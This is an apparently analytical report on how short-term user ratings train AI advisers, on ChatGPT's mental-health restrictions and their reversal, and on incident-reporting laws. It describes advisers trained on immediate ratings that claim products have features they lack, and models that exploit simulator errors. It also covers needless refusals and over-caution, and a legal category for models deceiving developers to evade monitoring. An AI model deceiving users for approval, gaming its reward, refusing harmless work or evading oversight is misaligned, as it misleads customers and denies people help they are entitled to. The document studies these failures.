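As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. The table shows the final shopping results for Llama-2-7B. DPO trains the adviser directly on the comparisons. PPO first trains a reward model on them, then trains the adviser to score highly on that model. The researchers rescaled satisfaction from a five-point scale to a range of −1 to 1.

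| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Since no purchase can score below −1, an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable and would have done better to buy nothing. Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern with restaurants and courses. Immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered utility, while hindsight feedback raised utility.

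*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at what the advisers trained on immediate ratings told customers. The researchers varied what the adviser knew about the cheapest product and recorded how often it said that the product had the feature the customer wanted. These are the figures for Llama-3-8B:

| Feature in the product table | Claimed before training | Claimed after training |
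|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Training made the adviser answer yes almost regardless of the facts. The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that the adviser's statements no longer reflected its beliefs about the products, which were mostly as accurate as before. The study used the advisers from the earlier experiments, so it isn't an independent replication.

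### Human shoppers

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with Llama-3-8B advisers, half with each kind of training. Participants received a requirement, asked about features and prices, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service, and buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

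| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The advisers received almost the same first ratings, and only the second ratings showed which adviser was better. An A/B test that relied on the first ratings would have missed the difference, much as OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy in GPT-4o.

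The purchases were imaginary and the session took about five minutes, so the study shows how information about the outcome changes a rating, but not what happens when people have to live with a decision for months.

To check the simulated customer, the researchers asked 30 people to compare two shops in each of ten cases. The majority agreed with the model in all ten. This is encouraging, but the result would not be very surprising even if the true rate of agreement were around 75%.

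### Effects outside the shop

Training on shopping conversations also changed the models' results on unrelated tests. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that language models tend to answer falsely, the hindsight-trained model was more accurate than the one trained on immediate ratings. HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise invented content, and TrustLLM covers several kinds of trustworthiness. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B.

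| Test | Before shopping training | Immediate ratings | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering: accuracy | 57% | 50% | 58% |
| HaluEval, summaries: accuracy | 58% | 51% | 60% |
| TrustLLM, invented content: average accuracy | 44% | 43% | 50% |
| TrustLLM, answers that shift with the user's preference | 68.5% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| TrustLLM, refusals to reveal private details | 62% | 58% | 71% |

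HaluEval consists of yes-or-no questions, so a score of 50% is no better than guessing. Immediate ratings lowered scores on it more than hindsight feedback raised them. The effects on sycophancy, in the fourth row, were small in both directions, and the researchers give no margins of error for these results. The rise in refusals is welcome when someone asks for a stranger's e-mail address, but a model that had become more reluctant to answer in general would also score higher.

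### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate simulator can still be useful, because the adviser's words don't affect the simulator's mistakes. To test this, they replaced the large simulator with the adviser's own, much weaker model. With PPO, true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate ratings.

But the adviser can benefit from a simulator error that it didn't cause. In the example with prices, recommending the $1,010 television scores 1 if it turns out to be 8K and −1 if it doesn't. Recommending the $1,438 model scores 1 if the cheaper one isn't 8K and 0.70 if it is. Recommending the cheaper model therefore scores higher on average only if that model has at least an 87% chance of being 8K. If the simulator wrongly puts that chance at 95%, training will favour the cheaper model, and real customers will often be disappointed.

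*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) similarly warns that a model trained to imitate students can learn to exploit the scorer's errors when the scorer is a language model. The risk is probably greater for medical or career advice than for shopping, where the simulator can check most answers against a table.

Even an accurate simulator may reveal too little. In one case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained adviser mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. The purchase met the requirement, so the customer learned nothing in hindsight to complain about. Liang and colleagues attribute this failure to partial hindsight, which doesn't cover the products a customer didn't buy. When they tested a version that revealed everything, satisfaction and utility rose together. Real users rarely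 get that much information about the options they didn't choose.

### Benefits that nobody sees

Hindsight is better at exposing bad purchases than missed opportunities. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information. If an adviser wrongly said that no television was 8K, the customer would leave with a utility of 0 instead of 1 and never discover the mistake. Similarly, a patient whom an assistant talks out of a useful treatment may never learn that it would have helped.

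The hindsight-trained advisers did not simply learn to discourage every purchase, because that would have given them a utility of 0. The comparisons between shops probably helped, since a customer would prefer a shop where they had found something suitable. An assistant trained on separate ratings wouldn't have this protection.

A simulator could also reintroduce the uneven reporting that hindsight is meant to correct. Suppose it describes 90% of the harms that would follow from advice but only 50% of the benefits, perhaps because people write more about harms. By the break-even formula for coding agents, training would then favour recommending an action only if it succeeded more than 64% of the time. The shopping experiments can't show whether simulators have this bias, because suitable and unsuitable televisions are equally easy to recognise.

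### Consequences that take years

Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight becomes more accurate as the rater sees further ahead. After N periods, the error in comparing two advisers is at most

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

where R is the difference between the best and worst possible reward in one period, and γ is how much each period counts relative to the one before. The largest possible difference between two advisers is R / (1 − γ), so γ^(N+1) is the share of it that could still be hidden.

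This share shrinks exponentially, but sometimes slowly. If each month counts 99% as much as the previous one, then in the worst case 88% of the possible difference could still be hidden after a year, and 54% after five years. A television's resolution is obvious on the first day, but a change of career or a decision to end a relationship may be closer to the worst case. A simulation can cover more years without taking years to run, but errors are likely to build up in a long simulation, and the researchers acknowledge that complex, drawn-out consequences will need better methods.

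### Delayed ratings from real users

Thumbs ratings on Claude offer a rough natural test of hindsight. *Who's in Charge?* examined conversations that could have led users to believe something false, adopt a moral judgement that wasn't their own, or act against their values. Users rated all three kinds more positively than average. Ratings were well below average when the transcript showed that users had acted against their values or adopted a moral judgement that wasn't their own, often with signs of regret. But when it showed that users had adopted a false belief, ratings stayed above average, presumably because the users still believed it.

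A later rating is therefore useful only if the user has learned something in the meantime. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this by having participants discuss five questions about science, logic and probability with an AI adviser. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the adviser 67% of the time if it had a record of being right and 21% of the time if it had a record of being wrong. Without the answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, so experience alone did not teach people to distrust the bad adviser.

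*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected delayed ratings in everyday use. A browser extension prompted eight people to rate conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, then prompted them again when an e-mail on the same subject suggested they might have acted on the advice. Over two weeks, it recorded 182 conversations and obtained second ratings for 71, on average 44 hours after the first. Trust fell in 32 cases and rose in 8. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it no longer applied.

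This is weak evidence about the size of the effect. Of the five measures, only trust changed by a statistically significant amount, and 69% of the recorded conversations concerned homework. The study had no comparison group, and high first ratings tend to fall when people rate again anyway. One participant said the repeated questions had made them more critical. The researchers also can't rule out hindsight bias, which can make sensible advice look foolish after bad luck. Good and bad luck should balance out over many ratings unless people report bad luck more often.

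*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a much larger trial by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which 2,302 people had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group talked about hobbies. About 95% returned two to three weeks later, so the trial avoided most of the problem of missing reports. Three-quarters of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the advice, but they were no more likely than the control group to say it had made them feel better.

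Unexpectedly, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse straight afterwards than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. A model trained on users' mood at the end of a conversation could therefore learn to steer them away from their problems. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that immediate effects can also look too favourable. An AI that sought a relationship with its users improved their mood in the moment, but the benefit faded over repeated sessions, and the AI did not improve their psychological or social health.

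None of these studies used its delayed measurements to train an assistant. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) comes closer. It describes training Ash, a mental-health chatbot, to raise the predicted chance that a user will return, with measures of the user's welfare limiting how it does so. But the comparisons relied on simulated users, and a person may stop returning because they have recovered.

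*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that developers rarely measure long-term outcomes and have trouble turning them into frequent training signals. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, published in November 2026, still describes heavy reliance on short-term ratings. The trial by Luettgau and colleagues shows that researchers can follow up with nearly all participants over a few weeks. But it produced about 2,200 outcomes, while Liang and colleagues used 10,000 simulated comparisons to train an adviser for a single task.

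## ChatGPT after reports of mental-health harm: restrictions and their partial reversal

Follow-up surveys work well for everyday advice, but developers usually learn of a conversation's worst outcomes from journalists and lawyers, often months later. In 2025, such reports led OpenAI to make ChatGPT more cautious with people in distress. Complaints that it was too cautious then led the company to partly reverse the change.

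OpenAI's staff and advisers studied cases like those in the lawsuits, changed the rules for how the model should behave, and trained it to follow them. Nothing suggests that OpenAI turned the lawsuits directly into rewards. Staff and advisers could therefore deliberately give a death more weight than a complaint, but they could consider only the outcomes they knew about.

### From enthusiastic e-mails to a lawsuit

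Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March 2025, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of e-mails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The e-mails were an early sign that the chatbot was destabilising some people, but these users would presumably have given it a thumbs-up.

In April, the month of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, a 16-year-old Californian named Adam Raine died by suicide. His family alleges that ChatGPT discussed methods with him more than 200 times, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). His parents sued in August, the same month OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model, so the best-documented case predated the new model.

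On 4 August, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes missed signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It added reminders to take breaks and said ChatGPT would soon stop giving verdicts on questions such as whether to leave a boyfriend. On 26 August, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" and described a fault in the safeguards, in which ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but give a harmful answer after many more messages.

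A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI promised parental controls and a system that would send some sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which spend longer on the context before they answer. By late September, the company was testing this system, and some users objected strongly. In *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, Nolan (2025) reports complaints that ChatGPT switched models without notice or consent. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch applied to one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked (quoted in Willison, 2025).

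On 3 October, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model. Eleven days later, Altman wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental-health concerns. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* quotes his admission that the restrictions had made the chatbot "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". Altman said OpenAI had mitigated the serious problems and could safely relax the restrictions in most cases. Verified adults would be able to generate erotica from December.

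### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI published the evidence for that claim on 27 October, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). More than 170 clinicians had helped, for example by writing ideal responses and rating the model's answers. OpenAI estimated that, in real use, the rate of responses that fell short of its rules had dropped by 65% both in conversations about severe mental-health symptoms and in those about self-harm, and by 80% in those showing emotional reliance on ChatGPT.

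OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the percentage of responses that did not break the company's rules in difficult test conversations.

| Test | 15 August version | 3 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm: stated intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

The first two tests were new, and OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly, so they probably exaggerate the improvement. Failures fell by 90% on the first test, compared with 65% in real use. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found 39–52% fewer undesired responses.

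A model could also score 100% on all four tests by refusing every request, because a refusal breaks no rule. The addendum doesn't measure how often the new version refused harmless requests, the drawback Altman had described two weeks earlier.

Many of the users who receive more cautious treatment may not need it, because the conversations OpenAI wants to catch are rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and it accepts some false alarms to find them. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Out of 100,000 users, it would flag 135 of the 150 at risk and about 1,000 others. About seven of every eight flagged users would not need the more cautious treatment.

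### What became of the loosening

Usage figures drop quickly when users lose enthusiasm. The Decoder, summarising the New York Times investigation, reports that Turley declared a "Code Orange" in October because of competitive pressure. The new model wasn't connecting with users, and the company wanted to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

OpenAI acknowledged that November's GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on mental-health tests than the October model, though still better than the August one. By February 2026, as OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o permanently, users were calling GPT-5.2 cold (Fortune, 2026).

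On 3 March, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) announced a model with fewer unnecessary refusals and less moralising, in response to user feedback. In one example, a user asked for help calculating trajectories for long-distance archery. GPT-5.2 began with a long explanation of what it couldn't help with, while GPT-5.3 asked about the bow and the distance.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports how safety scores changed. The scores are again the percentage of responses that broke no rules, and the last two rows come from long simulated conversations.

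| Test | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 87.4% | 92.3% | 89.5% |
| Sexual content | 93.0% | 92.6% | 86.6% |
| Non-violent crime | 65.6% | 83.2% | 92.1% |
| Self-harm, long conversations | 84.5% | 92.0% | 91.1% |
| Emotional reliance, long conversations | 94.5% | 95.2% | 99.2% |

On the first test, failures rose from 7.7% to 10.5%, or by about a third. OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses about self-harm when it tried the model on real users, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. Other scores improved, so a model can refuse less without becoming less safe in every respect. Neither document gives a refusal rate for either version, so readers can't weigh the possible loss of safety against how much usefulness the loosening restored.

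OpenAI postponed the erotic "adult mode", the most publicised part of the loosening, from December to early 2026, then shelved it indefinitely in March. According to The Next Web, models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. The software meant to keep minors out misjudged about one user in ten, and advisers warned of unhealthy emotional attachments. Some investors thought the likely profit too small for the risk. OpenAI said it would study the long-term effects of such conversations before releasing the feature, so in this case it chose to wait for outcomes that are slow to appear. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date.

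Meanwhile, OpenAI tried to apply its caution more precisely. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can consult in later conversations if there is a serious safety concern. In tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updates improved the rate of safe responses by 50%. OpenAI also checked whether the notes made everyday responses worse, and found that users had no meaningful preference between responses written with and without them. That check was missing in October, and it would still overlook harm that falls mainly on a small group, such as bereaved people whose messages resemble those of someone in danger.

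In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a stricter version of ChatGPT for teenagers. According to *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026), it applies to every user the company detects as under 18 and bars the chatbot from using romantic language or suggesting that it has feelings. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) objects that OpenAI could protect adults in the same way but chooses not to. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) reports that when the advocacy group Common Sense Media tested the teen version, it found that guardrails did not work as OpenAI had said.

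Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, exactly a year after Altman's post. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) summarises the states' claims, which include encouraging delusions, failing to discourage suicide and misleading parents about safety. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, 2026) reports 33 coordinated cases by December.

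Lawsuit counts are a one-sided source of information. A bereaved family can take OpenAI to court, but someone who received a needless refusal has little to sue over and will probably just complain or leave. The counts also don't show whether the restrictions worked, because a new lawsuit may concern a model that predates them.

### Do newer models refuse more?

In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) found that the newer model refused less often than the older one in three of the four model families they tested. If harm reports made models steadily more cautious, each generation should refuse more than the last. The test used 726 prompts written by specialists in provoking harmful answers. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined outright substantially less often than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Mistral's newer model refused slightly less than its predecessor,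 and Alibaba's refused more.

The prompts were meant to produce harm, so this was more than a reduction in needless caution. The share that succeeded rose from 4–7% with GPT-4o to 26–27% with GPT-5, and from under 3% to 19–20% between the Claude models. Elsewhere, the paper gives overall increases of 8% and 10%, which don't match these rates, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

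Different groups of annotators rated the two generations, and the second group might have been stricter. Strictness alone is unlikely to explain the rise, though, because Mistral's newer model was rated less harmful than its older one. The rise might be partly due to OpenAI training GPT-5 to give partial or general answers where an earlier model might have refused, since annotators could have judged some of those answers mildly harmful.

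The study's prompts covered illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour, so the results are good evidence against a general drift towards refusal. They can't show whether models became more cautious about mental health. OpenAI's own scores suggest that ChatGPT became more cautious about mental health in October 2025, and that its level of caution then fluctuated.

### Giving caution a visible cost

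Separate tests measure false refusals, or refusals of harmless requests. XSTest pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar structure. For example, a pair might ask how to kill a frozen computer program and how to kill a neighbour. OR-Bench uses harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. A model that refuses everything would fail these tests completely, despite getting a perfect score on a harm test.

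Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both kinds of error in 21 openly available models, mostly older ones. These are some of the OR-Bench results:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

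Across all 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts was almost uncorrelated with the rate of answering harmful ones (−0.03). Airavata, for example, refused two-fifths of the harmless prompts and still answered many harmful ones. In another test, Llama-3-8B refused to respond to someone who said they were proud to be Jewish, apparently because it treated the subject itself as risky.

Despite the missing correlation, a developer who makes a given model less quick to refuse will usually see it refuse fewer harmless requests but answer more harmful ones. The correlation can be missing across models because they differ in how well they distinguish the two kinds of request, and a better model can do well on both measures.

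False refusal rates also changed differently across model families over time. On a test about hate speech, they rose from 6.6% with Llama-2-7B to 8.6% with Llama-3.1-8B, while the Qwen models' rates stayed low. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a developer's training choices matter more than a model's size or generation, though they compared only a few generations.

A false-refusal test for ChatGPT's mental-health rules might include prompts from a novelist writing about a suicide, a widow describing her grief and a nurse asking about overdoses. Suppose a stricter version raises the rate of safe responses in dangerous conversations from 90% to 95%, and the rate of refusals in harmless ones from 1% to 8%. The stricter version would score better on a test that measured only harm. Of 1,000 conversations flagged by the detector described earlier, about 120 would be dangerous and 880 harmless.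 In these conversations, the stricter version would prevent 6 bad responses and cause about 62 needless refusals, roughly ten for each bad response prevented.

Such a test shows the downside of refusing, but it counts all refusals equally. The archer loses a few minutes, while someone who has finally decided to talk about their depression might lose much more. The test might not even count a polite referral to a hotline as a refusal.

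### Severe harm and uncounted help

Ten needless refusals may be justified if they prevent one response that could contribute to a death. Altman defended the restrictions by citing "the seriousness of the issue", which is a strong argument because a suicide is irreversible, whereas a company can lift a restriction after five months, as OpenAI partly did. Waiting for a full count of benefits would also have left many people exposed. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes an estimate that 0.07% of users equals 560,000 people. On the same basis, the 0.15% with signs of suicidal planning or intent would be 1.2 million people a week.

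The argument is weaker if the restrictions also take help away from people at risk. Suppose that, among 10,000 people with suicidal thoughts, a freer conversation would lead two to attempt suicide and dissuade five others who would otherwise have done so. The two might appear in news stories or court records, but the five probably wouldn't. A restriction that removed both effects would seem to have prevented two attempts, but there would be three more attempts overall. If the freer conversation dissuaded only one person, the restriction would be right. OpenAI's published figures can't be used to distinguish these cases, because they are based on grades of the model's responses and don't include what happened to the people who received them.

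The available evidence of benefit is thin. Nolan reports that almost 6,000 people signed a petition to keep GPT-4o, which said that its signers "continue to benefit" from the model in distinct and meaningful ways. Those users chose to sign, and people who had become unhealthily dependent on the model might have said the same, as might those who wrote to Altman in March 2025. Nolan also cites a survey of 6,000 regular AI users in which companionship and therapy was the most common use, but this shows demand, not whether anyone got better. The British trial of personal advice from GPT-4o found no lasting improvement in how people felt compared with talking about hobbies. That is evidence against a large average benefit, but only weak evidence about the effect on people in a crisis.

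A trial could test the restrictions more directly. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI, they agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71–77% of the time. Where clinicians disagree, a developer could randomly assign the more cautious or the freer response without withholding one that experts agree is better. It could then ask consenting users weeks later how they were and whether they had sought help. Suicide attempts would be too rare to compare in a trial of a few thousand people, so the trial would have to measure more common outcomes, such as distress and contact with a doctor.

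## Incident-reporting rules and databases: records of harm without records of benefit

OpenAI learned of some of the worst outcomes among ChatGPT's users from lawsuits and the press. Several governments now want developers to report serious harm themselves, and researchers keep public databases of harm reported in the news. An incident report, whether voluntary or required by law, records harm or near-harm involving an AI system, and nobody files one when the system works.

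Incident reports record harms but not benefits, so g, the reported share of good outcomes, is zero in the odds formula. Advertisers have the opposite problem because they never hear of refusals, but they can divide purchases by the number of clicks they paid for to get a rate. Incident reports rarely include a count of uses, which is needed to calculate a rate of harm.

### What developers must report, and how fast

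The European Union's rule is Article 73 of its AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the current text, which applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or help the police. The company that supplies the system must report any serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* lists the harms that count:

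- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

*AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) warns that authorities will find it hard to apply the threshold for "serious" uniformly.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers only the largest models, those whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

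- someone tampers with or steals the model's weights, and a person dies or is injured
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- the developer loses control of the model, and a person dies or is injured
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four categories and sets a shorter deadline.

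| | EU, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days after becoming aware of the incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that it happened |
| Shorter deadlines | 10 days for a death, 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
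| Applies in December 2026? | Not in practice | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | No, starts on 1 January 2027 |

All these deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, so they limit only the time it then takes to report it. If a family finds a chatbot's messages six months after a death and a lawyer writes to the developer a month later, a report filed on the last permitted day arrives more than seven months after the death.

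Much of the harm that developers worry about also falls outside the definitions. A single suicide after months of conversations, as in the Raine case, doesn't seem to fit any of California's four categories. The EU's list of high-risk uses doesn't include general conversation. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 also did not cover a hacking incident at OpenAI, an omission that the law's sponsor, Scott Wiener, called a mistake.

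### Which duties apply in December 2026

It is unclear when the EU's duty to report incidents involving high-risk AI systems begins. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, most of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, including the reporting duty in Article 73. But in July the EU postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until those rules apply, the category of system that the duty covers does not legally exist. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, therefore gives the two later dates as the start of the reporting duty.

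The European Union's amending regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and to countries that were slow to set up their authorities. It also confirms that a system already on the market before the new dates takes on no new obligations as long as its design stays the same. Some of the oldest systems may therefore never enter the records.

A separate European duty now applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include the most capable models behind chat assistants. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the July changes did not postpone the obligations on general-purpose models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes a voluntary code under which developers of these models agree to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay", and to correct the cause.

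Of the US states of California, New York and Illinois, only California has a reporting duty in force. New York has opened registration for its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law that also takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

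Outsiders will learn little from the Californian reports. The state's emergency office may pass them to legislators, the governor and other agencies, but CalMatters (2025) notes that the public can't obtain them through records requests. The office will publish an anonymised yearly summary from 2027, and New York's first summary is due in 2028.

### What the public databases hold

The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, relies mainly on news coverage. Anyone can submit an article about an event in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Editors decide whether the event qualifies and group all the articles about it under one incident. Sean McGregor, who started the project, modelled it on aviation accident records. His paper *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2021) argues that developers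 should be able to look up past failures so they can avoid repeating them.

The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses software to find and classify news stories. It separates incidents, where harm occurred, from hazards, where harm could plausibly have followed. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) says the EU wants its own reporting to align with the monitor.

Neither database sets a reporting deadline. A chatbot's public blunder may appear within days, while a slow harm appears only after a court case or an investigation makes the news. The AI Incident Database includes a 1983 incident in which a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight for American missiles, 37 years before the database opened. The number of recorded incidents may therefore drop in the latest few months only because some articles haven't been written yet.

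News outlets also cover some harms more than others. They will report an insult from a famous company's chatbot but may not report a letter that wrongly denies someone a benefit. A rise in a database's yearly entries could mean more harm, more use of AI, more journalists covering the subject or more work by the database's editors.

### Why a count of harms settles so little

Suppose two assistants answer questions about medicines and every serious harm gets reported. The last two rows use information that no incident database contains.

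| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harms reported in a year | 40 | 10 |
| Uses in a year | 20 million | 1 million |
| Serious harms per million uses | 2 | 10 |
| Serious harms prevented per million uses | 3 | 30 |

A looks four times as dangerous as B on the count alone, but B looks five times as dangerous as A after dividing by the number of uses. B also prevents three harms for each one it causes, perhaps because people ask it harder questions. If its developer trained it to turn away half of its users at random, B would cause 5 fewer harms and prevent 15 fewer for every million uses it had before the change.

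Even these figures don't settle whether B should act less, because a sensible developer would choose which requests to refuse. Suppose the riskiest tenth of B's uses causes 6 of the 10 harms but prevents only 2 of the 30 harms that B prevents overall. Refusing those requests would be a clear improvement. A developer therefore needs data on both harms and benefits for each type of request. Differences in severity also complicate the comparison, as they did for ChatGPT's mental-health restrictions.

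### The older parallel in drug safety

Regulators have collected reports of suspected drug reactions since the 1960s, after thalidomide injured thousands of babies. The reports are called spontaneous because doctors, patients and companies send them in without a schedule. They can reveal a rare reaction that a trial of a few thousand patients would miss.

Reports of adverse drug reactions are very incomplete. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had compared the reports with a fuller count. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, or about 17 reactions for every report. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Ten reports could therefore mean about 56 reactions or 500, and a regulator who doesn't know the reporting rate can't estimate the risk.

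Reporting also depends on how serious a reaction is. Among the general-practice studies that allowed a comparison, the median under-reporting was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. The more serious reactions were therefore about four times as likely to be reported as reactions overall.

Differences like this can reverse a ranking. In the example above, suppose users report only 5% of A's serious harms, because A is an obscure feature inside other software, and 50% of B's. The same reports would then imply 40 harms per million uses for A and 20 for B.

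Publicity can quickly change the share of harms that get reported. In 2007, the maker of a thyroid medicine sold in New Zealand changed the tablets' inactive ingredients and appearance but not the active drug. *Thyroxine: anatomy of a health scare* (Kate Faasse, Tim Cundy and Keith Petrie, 2009) describes how the authorities, who had received 14 reports about the medicine in 30 years, received more than 1,400 in 18 months as the press and television covered patients' complaints. The monthly rate rose roughly 2,000-fold. Some patients may have had real trouble adjusting to the new tablets, but nobody could tell from the surge how large the risk was. Lawsuits against an AI company could have a similar effect by prompting other families to look through old chats.

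Drug regulators treat spontaneous reports as grounds for suspicion, which they then test in other ways. The US Food and Drug Administration tells users of its adverse-event database that a report doesn't prove the drug caused the event, and that the data can't show how often an event happens.

One common screening method doesn't require a count of users. It compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a given reaction with the share for other drugs. If 8 of 100 reports about one drug mention liver damage, compared with 1 in 100 for all others, the ratio is 8 and the drug is worth investigating. But this ratio doesn't measure risk either. If a television programme prompts 50 more patients to report liver damage, the share rises to 58 of 150 and the ratio to about 39, although the drug is as safe as before.

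Drug regulators receive evidence of benefits as well as harms. Before a drug goes on sale, its maker normally has to show in controlled trials that it works. Afterwards, under international guidelines from 2012, companies regularly submit reports that estimate how many patients have taken the drug and weigh new evidence of benefit against new evidence of harm. A regulator who receives an alarming report about a heart drug therefore already has an estimate of how many heart attacks the drug prevents, whereas there is usually no comparable estimate of the benefits of a general-purpose AI assistant.

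### Learning from ordinary successes

In *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014), the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel objects to learning mainly from failures. If something goes wrong once in 10,000 times, investigators study the one case and ignore the other 9,999. Hollnagel argues that work usually goes well because people adjust to conditions the rules don't cover, and that the same adjustments occasionally lead to failures. An investigator who sees only the failures may ban a habit that usually prevents accidents.

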